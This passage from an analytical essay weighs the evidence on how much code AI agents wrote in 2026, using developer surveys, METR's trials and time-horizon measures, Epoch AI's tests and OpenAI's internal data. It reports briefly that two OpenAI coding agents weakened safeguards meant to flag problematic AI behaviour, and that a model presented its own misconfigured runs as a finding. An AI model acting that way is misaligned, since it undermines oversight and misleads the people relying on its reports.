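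The web developers' answers suggest much heavier use. *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026* (Greif, 2026) reports that the average share of AI-generated code rose from 28% in 2025 to 54%. According to CyberMaterial, 63% of respondents generated more than half of their code with AI, and 27% generated at least 90%. But the question covered every kind of AI tool, including autocomplete and chatbots. People who already use and care about AI are also more likely to fill in a survey about it, according to the survey's introduction (quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*).

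The best evidence on whether agents wrote most of the code is JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). JetBrains set regional quotas and adjusted the results to resemble the world's developers, including those who don't use its products. It asked separately about code written by agents, code developers wrote with some AI help and code they wrote alone. About 22% of developers had agents write more than 80% of their code. When JetBrains grouped developers with similar habits, 31% were "agentic coders", whose agents wrote 84% of their code on average. The largest group, 47%, had agents write a good deal of their code but still preferred to write much of it themselves with AI help.

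The percentages are approximate because respondents estimated them from memory, choosing ranges such as 21% to 40%, and JetBrains used the middle of each range. As a result, the averages for the three types of code add up to about 112%. JetBrains also sells programming tools, including AI ones. But errors of this size could hardly turn 22% into a majority. Agent use was growing quickly, so the February figure was probably lower than the summer one.

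### METR's trials

None of these surveys shows whether agents made people faster. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has studied this with randomised trials. In the first, the 2025 study that Patel had raised with Amodei, developers took 19% longer with AI. That result is now mainly of historical interest. On 24 February 2026, METR (2026) published an update based on a second trial, whose estimates point to a speedup.

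The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They submitted more than 800 tasks that they intended to do on their own open-source projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI, and the developer recorded how long the task took. Because the assignment was random, the tasks where AI was allowed should have been about as difficult as the others, and a difference in average time should have reflected the effect of AI.

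| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | Original group | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025 | Ten from the original group | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

If tasks take 18% less time, a developer can do about 1.22 times as much work. But both new intervals include zero, so these results alone don't rule out that AI made no difference.

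METR itself considers the new estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join the study because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

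An example with mostly invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has four tasks that take 5 hours each with or without AI, and a fifth that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI reduces the total from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45%. If the developer keeps the fifth task out of the trial to avoid having to do it without AI, the trial will show no saving.

An outside analysis of METR's data suggests that AI helped most on the missing tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI made developers 6% faster overall, but 12% faster on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially. The largest estimate for any developer was 25%. These gains are modest, but they come only from tasks that developers were willing to risk doing without AI.

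Other problems made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. People who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long a task had taken, because they did other work while they waited. METR concluded that the true gain was probably larger than its estimates, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much larger.

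Developers' refusals to work without AI are in some ways more informative about the "default" than the estimates. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Someone who turns down paid work on their own project because they would have to do half of it by hand has adopted a new default. But METR thought the refusals affected only a minority of developers and tasks. It also let participants use any AI tool, so those who refused to work without AI were not always refusing to work without agents.

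People reported much larger gains when METR asked them directly. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, from February to April. The median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed can rise more than value because AI encourages people to do tasks that were not worth the time before. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, although the project barely needs one.

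METR gives good reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Developers in the first trial had overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's own employees, who knew about that mistake, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of a tenfold gain or more. METR could inspect published work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

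A manager of 20 programmers at a non-profit organisation told Understanding AI that the team had more than doubled its monthly pull requests over the past year. That is a large change at an employer far from Silicon Valley's AI laboratories. The figure is based on records, but pull requests are only a rough measure of output.

### Whether the code was any good

Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer science professor, helped lead studies of this question. *A.I. Isn't Coming for Every White-Collar Job. At Least Not Yet* (Metz, The New York Times, 20 February 2026) quotes him as saying that the tools brought "significant speedups" in the amount of code people produced, "but that came at a cost". The cost was technical debt, including security holes that attackers could use to steal data. Technical debt typically slows a project in the long term, so a team that measures only its first few months with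 AI may overestimate the benefit.

The Pragmatic Engineer found similar complaints among people who build software tools. Dax Raad, the creator of the coding agent OpenCode, warned that agents lowered the standard of what teams released, discouraged them from tidying up old code and did not speed them up. His criticism is somewhat more credible because it goes against his commercial interest. The chief technology officer of Sentry, which makes software for tracking errors, thought AI made it easier to start a project but produced bloated code that slowed it down later. At least one company had begun requiring senior engineers to approve junior colleagues' AI-assisted changes.

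Many of the other figures come from companies that sell tools for checking code, which benefit when customers worry about AI's mistakes. One of them, Sonar, reported that 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code and that 38% found it harder to review than a colleague's. It also reported that users of its SonarQube product were 44% less likely to suffer outages caused by AI-written code, but teams that pay for such a product are probably more careful to begin with. CodeRabbit sells automated code review, so its research on AI-written code warrants the same caution.

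According to *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!*, Sonar collected the answers in October 2025, before Opus 4.5 and the improvement that Karpathy and Söderström noticed in December. The survey's age also makes it weak evidence about the quality of the code that agents were writing by late February.

It found that only 48% of the developers always checked AI-generated code before committing it. A developer who lets an agent write nearly everything and skips the check is still vibe coding, even in a professional job. So the share of developers who practised agentic engineering in the full sense was probably smaller than the share whose agents wrote most of their code.

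By April developers had become somewhat less worried. Stack Overflow found that the share who strongly agreed that accuracy was an obstacle to using agents had fallen from 57% in 2025 to 47%, and the share who strongly agreed that security was an obstacle had fallen from 56% to 44%. Among full-stack developers, 59% agreed that agents had improved the quality of their work. These are opinions, which can be unreliable: developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed. Still, better models could well have reduced some of the problems that earlier studies found, and academic studies did not yet cover those models.

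### Who had already made the change

Agent use varied noticeably with seniority. In Orosz's survey, 63% of engineers at staff level and above, the most senior technical grades, regularly used agents, compared with 46% of team leads and engineering managers. JetBrains found that about a quarter of senior developers had agents write more than 80% of their code, and that juniors were less likely to do so. Söderström's statement about Spotify's most senior engineers fits this pattern, but it is weak evidence of how their junior colleagues worked.

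The choice of tool also varied with the size of the employer. At the smallest companies, 75% of Orosz's respondents used Claude Code. GitHub Copilot was the most common tool at companies with more than 10,000 employees, though only about 140 respondents worked at companies that large. Copilot was becoming more like an agent, but Sawers notes that it still worked largely by suggesting code as a person typed. Orosz suspected that large companies had not finished approving Claude Code, which agrees with what Amodei had told Patel about lawyers and security staff.

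Differences between industries were about as large. Stack Overflow found that 55% of respondents in financial technology used agents daily, compared with 31% in banking and financial services, where the work is often similar but the companies tend to be older and more heavily regulated. In energy, the figure was 17%. Some of these groups must have been small in a survey of 1,100 people, so the exact percentages matter less than the spread.

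How much developers relied on agents also depended on the kind of software they wrote. Developers who mainly used JavaScript, TypeScript or Go, which are common in web applications and online services, told JetBrains that agents wrote 54% to 55% of their code. Those who worked in C and C++ still wrote 38% by hand, the largest share of any group. At a summit in San Francisco in February, an engineer who programmed embedded devices in C and assembly code told The Pragmatic Engineer that he still wrote more of his code by hand than with agents.

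In JetBrains' survey, 32% to 35% of developers in China, Japan and South Korea left more than 80% of their code to agents, about twice the share in Europe and the United Kingdom. The American press mostly missed this regional difference.

In February 2026, supervising agents was the normal way to work on Cherny's team at Anthropic, among Spotify's most senior engineers and probably at many start-ups building web software. A typical professional developer used AI regularly but still wrote or closely shaped much of the code, and might not have used an agent every day. Karpathy was right to say "increasingly", and reports that left out that word were premature by at least several months. Even developers who supervised agents rarely let one finish a job on its own, so their experience was better evidence for Amodei's March 2025 forecast about writing code than for the one he made at Davos.

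## March to December: how the forecast and the replies compared with events

Amodei's forecast of six to twelve months gave a range of 20 July 2026 to 20 January 2027, so about six and a half weeks remained in early December. By then the best models could match skilled engineers on many tasks whose results could be checked. They did much worse on the day-to-day work that AI companies gave them, and people still chose that work and judged the results.

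### What METR measured

METR, which ran the productivity trials, also estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In mid-January the leading model, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. On 14 January, six days before the Davos panel, Ajeya Cotra of METR gave a median guess of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with 20th and 80th percentiles of roughly 15 and 40 hours.

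By 5 March, Cotra thought this was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR estimated that Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after its predecessor, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few very long tasks and the newest models could complete nearly all of its tasks.

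METR then built a harder set of tasks. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them. Cotra's January guess therefore looks quite accurate after all, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

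Twenty-seven hours is a little over three working days. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gave a rounder figure of about a working week, which came from The Information. Neither figure is precise, because METR estimated most of the human completion times rather than measuring them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting the November figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

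Amodei was right about how fast models would improve. That speed is better established than how capable the models are, but their capability matters more for judging whether they could do the rest of an engineer's job, and it depends heavily on the kind of task.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had described this limit shortly before the early date. Agents inside AI companies were completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to verify. METR's examples were rewriting existing software, finding security holes and making programs run faster. Carlini's C compiler belongs in the first group. The agents were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement.

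### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Staff at Epoch AI, a research group that ranks models, collected tasks they regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded models' work on these tasks against the standard they expect of a colleague. Each task has a list of requirements, and Epoch could hand the task over only to a model that scores 100%.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that October's leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Newer models followed within weeks. Hong (2026) tested six in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%. If the tasks and grading stayed the same, the best score rose 17 points in three weeks.

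A score of 82% is still a failure by Epoch's standard, and it can be a long way from success. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one independently, it will meet all ten only about 14% of the time (0.82¹⁰). If the chance for each is 65%, it will meet all ten just over 1% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but someone still has to find and repair the faults before the work is usable.

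Some of the faults were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the tested models' output length, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A junior engineer might also set the limit too low, but an employer would expect someone to notice before writing up the results. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but still drew a chart too crowded to communicate much, while Epoch's designer produced a simple one.

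The result, "none on any task", makes the models look weaker than they were. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will always show models failing at the rest. Epoch's work is also mostly research and communication, and the models did better on its coding and data analysis. The test is useful evidence about the kind of judgement that software engineers share with other professionals, but weak evidence about software engineering as a whole.

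### Why both results can be right

Much of the difference comes from how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a computer can check the result automatically, such as by running a program's tests or verifying a proof. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Hassabis had given the same reason at Davos for treating coding as a special case.

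METR found the division within its own research. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the best recent designs, including those by Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been clearly below it.

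METR has only a few such tasks, and its researcher Matt Putz expects it to remain hard to establish trends on them. Sayash Kapoor, who had argued alongside Narayanan that AI would not replace software engineers, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

Software engineering contains both kinds of work. In the invented password-reset example, an agent could check that a used link no longer worked, but only if someone had thought to require it. METR's coding tasks begin after somebody has decided what counts as success. Booch and the other developers who answered Amodei in February were mostly discussing how people make that decision, and the November results support their view more than the time horizon alone suggests.

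### What happened inside OpenAI

Amodei arguably had the leading laboratories in mind at Davos, so their own records are the closest available test of his forecast. OpenAI published two sets of records. On 6 September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

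The second set, from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, showed more clearly how often agents succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, grouped by how long a person would have needed. The last two rows below are estimates calculated from those shares.

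| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied task length at 50% success | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied task length at 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The calculation converts each success rate *p* into log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), and assumes that these fall by a constant amount each time task length doubles. In October the log-odds were −0.16 for a typical task in the shorter band (about 2.8 hours) and −0.62 for one in the longer band (about 5.7 hours), a drop of 0.46. A success rate of 50% has log-odds of zero, which corresponds to a task about a third of a doubling shorter than 2.8 hours. A rate of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, which corresponds to a task nearly three and a half doublings shorter, or 16 minutes. With only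 two data points, the curve is uncertain, particularly at lengths so far outside both bands.

Even so, the estimates help explain why people could disagree about the same year. The length of task that OpenAI's agents had a 50% chance of completing grew more than two and a half times in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is fast, though slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. The length they could complete 80% of the time barely changed. The 80% figure matters more to an engineer who wants to hand over a job without supervising it.

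Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, drew the stronger conclusion from the same data that forecasters had badly overestimated current AI, though they had done their best before such data existed. Faisal reports that Naam put the horizon for real work at 80% success at an adjusted 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google. Horizons inferred from METR's chart were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, and the gap was growing.

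The contrast is real, but its size depends on the required success rate. METR's headline figure of 27 hours is for 50% success, and the corresponding estimate for OpenAI is about 2.2 hours, a gap of about twelvefold. Naam also inferred the longer horizons from models' scores on Epoch's general index of capabilities, which critics pointed out may not be the ideal measure. Others suggested that Anthropic might simply be far ahead of the two companies that had published data.

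OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. A researcher who sees an agent succeed at routine work will probably give it something harder next time, even if the new task would take a person just as long. The success rate would then understate how much the agents had improved. It could also overstate the improvement if researchers had learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

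The results also varied widely with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% when writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. The headline of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) called the weaker area "core software engineering". That is too broad, because serving code is a specialised field where small inefficiencies are expensive. But it is certainly software engineering, done among colleagues who know the tools well and do not have to persuade a sceptical bank.

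A 25% success rate is hard to reconcile with models doing "most, maybe all" of this work end to end. The figure predates the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and doesn't cover Anthropic's engineers, and the period of Amodei's forecast had not yet ended. But by mid-October at least one leading laboratory was still some distance from what he had described, and slow adoption can't explain the gap.

### The self-improvement loop

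Amodei had expected models to reach that point because they would help to build their successors. This part of his argument held up better. METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

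Amodei's February estimate of a 15% to 20% speed-up is too loosely defined to compare directly with this figure, but both indicate acceleration. METR also saw no bottleneck or steeply diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. Mowshowitz thought a naive extrapolation would have the loop closing fully in less than a year, which he considered extremely dangerous.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions freely. It acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that expected AI to double its pace of progress, and urged Anthropic to publish data like OpenAI's.

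A laboratory could also double its pace without automating its engineers' work, because people using agents can try many more ideas while still choosing the experiments and rejecting bad results. OpenAI's September account describes roughly this arrangement. The company planned to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028, more than a year after the later date in Amodei's forecast.

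### How much of the work people gave to agents

Use of agents grew faster than their reliability. OpenAI's researchers ran them throughout the day, often several at once. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher's use would have cost $2,400 a day in October, 62% more than in September. Use at the 90th percentile would have cost $23,000 a day, slightly more than double the September figure.

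One researcher in ten used at least $23,000 worth of computing a day, whereas TechRadar's summary of Udinmwen's article described researchers as "burning up to $23,000 a day". That figure is based on list prices and is probably well above what the computing cost OpenAI. Part of the increase may also have come from a switch to more expensive models or from changes to the harness. Spending on agents is a poor measure of what they accomplish, as is the share of code they write, for much the same reason.

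Outside the laboratories, developers in JetBrains' summer survey attributed 47% of code to agents. That was already above Kahn's January range for software companies other than Anthropic, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

Companies' spending also suggests that the delay in adopting AI was shorter than Kahn's argument about diffusion implied, at least for writing code. Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO访谈* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $44 billion in May, compared with Amodei's rounded figure of $10 billion for the whole of 2025. It also said, without giving a source, that Claude Code had more than half of the market for AI programming tools. Since Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, growth this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that only AI companies had adopted its tools.

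OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A company that learns this about its agents has a good reason to keep a person in charge of them instead of handing over whole jobs, however well the agents code. Developers had expected people to keep this kind of responsibility.

### Employment

Amodei's forecast about jobs covers a different period, May 2026 to May 2030, because he first gave it in May 2025 and allowed one to five years. A large fall in software employment by December would have been early in that period, so its absence proves little about the rest of the decade.

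Peter McCrory found in July that AI had not materially raised US unemployment, but this cannot settle the question for software either. If an occupation makes up 1% of the workforce and a tenth of its members lose their jobs and find no others, national unemployment rises by only 0.1 percentage points, which ordinary monthly changes would hide. The effect is even smaller if companies only stop hiring beginners, because many of those beginners will take other work or stay in education.

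People also disagree about what counts as losing a job to AI. An employer might hire fewer people because agents can do the work or, as Vembu had suggested in August, because paying for AI has used up the budget. At the $2,400 a day in OpenAI's figures, 250 working days of agent use would cost $600,000 at list prices, more than most employers pay an engineer. Few companies outside AI would spend anything like this, but even a much smaller sum per engineer could leave less money to hire graduates. Vacancies would fall in either case, so a count of them would not show the cause.

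OpenAI asked its researchers what they would hypothetically give up to keep their frontier coding agents, and the answers bear on the first explanation. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power. If everyone on a team of ten contributes equally, losing four people means each of the other six must do about 1.7 times as much to compensate. So these researchers seem to have valued the agents at roughly that much or more, which is far above Amodei's February figure. But METR's trials found that people judge such gains poorly, and the researchers did not actually have to give up any colleagues.

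OpenAI did not make that exchange. Its researchers' work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, partly because the company hired people and moved others into that work. This resembles the stage in Amodei's February list at which engineers take on new work rather than leave. But OpenAI is a very rich company in a fast-growing industry, and the Indian exporters that sell engineers' time are much less able to find new work for everyone.

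### The January forecast comes back

A video interview with Amodei appeared on 16 May, and Huxiu published a Chinese transcript the next day. Its original headline called the interview his latest. The introduction said that the conversation took place in January, but a reader who skipped that sentence would have thought Amodei had renewed his warning.

Amodei's passages on software repeated his 20 January interview with The Wall Street Journal almost point by point. He called Opus 4.5 Anthropic's latest model, although Opus 4.6 had replaced it in February.

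Huxiu also presented Amodei's hypothetical remark about engineers who did only 10% of the work as fact. It wrote in the page's description that he had revealed that Claude Opus could already complete 90% of software development by itself. As in January, the error made the forecast sound more certain and more advanced than it was.

The transcript contains one proposal that English-language reports of the interview had largely overlooked. Asked how society should adapt, Amodei began with measurement. Anthropic's Economic Index tracks which tasks people give to Claude, and whether they use it to automate the work or to assist with it. He argued that until somebody can measure how the transition is unfolding, any policy on it will be made blindly. This was sensible advice, since much of the argument about his own forecast relied on measures that weren't comparable.

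The timing of the video was unfortunate, because by May Amodei was publicly emphasizing a more reassuring account. Anyone who watched the January interview as if it were new heard the gloomier one.

In early September, posts on social media again repeated "6 to 12 months", a phrase from Amodei's January remarks at Davos. Counting from September would move the deadline to between March and September 2027. Repeating the phrase this way gives a forecast a reputation for always being a year away, even when its author has not renewed it. Amodei had already loosened his dates in February, in the interview with Patel.

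### Who changed their minds

Some of the people who had argued in the winter moved closer together. By October Vembu had come closer to the Jevons argument, and Amodei gave more weight to the work that people would keep. Within weeks, the forecaster Cotra had instead come to expect faster progress. In late February, Huang had still not changed his view of software.

Karpathy, who had dismissed agents as recently as October 2025, changed his view the most. He discussed them that spring in the interview at Sequoia's AI Ascent event. Dubach quotes him as saying that he had "never felt more behind as a programmer". After the models improved in December, he asked for larger and larger pieces of work, and the results were fine until he could not remember when he had last corrected one. He trusted the system more and more, and then, he said, "I was vibe coding".

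That last remark is a little awkward for the term he had promoted in February, because it describes drifting back into the unchecked coding the term was meant to exclude. He still defended the distinction, and thought people who were very good at agentic engineering gained far more than the tenfold advantage programmers used to attribute to their best colleagues.

When he did look at the code, it sometimes gave him "a little bit of a heart attack" because, although it worked, it was bloated, repetitive and brittle. He left people in charge of taste, design and deciding what to ask for, and let agents do the rest. This division of labour may be temporary, since he saw nothing fundamental to stop AI companies from training models for taste as well, only that they had not done it yet.

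Karpathy's explanation for the models' unevenness anticipated the November results. A model that could reorganise a 100,000-line program would also advise him to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, even though he needed to bring the car. He thought models excelled in areas that companies had included in their reinforcement learning and struggled elsewhere. He also thought almost everything could eventually be automated, in an order that depended mainly on how easily people could verify the results.

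He also thought employers should stop testing applicants with small programming puzzles and instead ask them to build a big project, such as a version of Twitter for agents. The employer would then have ten coding agents try to break into it. Applicants could let agents write all the code but would still be responsible for the site's security.

The name stayed in use through the year, including in Willison's guide and IBM's explainer, but the boundary it was meant to mark weakened. By October even Osmani had moved far from the insistence on human review in February. Karpathy expected people to remain the bottleneck in another way. He said they could outsource their thinking but not their understanding, and that somebody still had to know what the team was trying to build and why it was worth doing.
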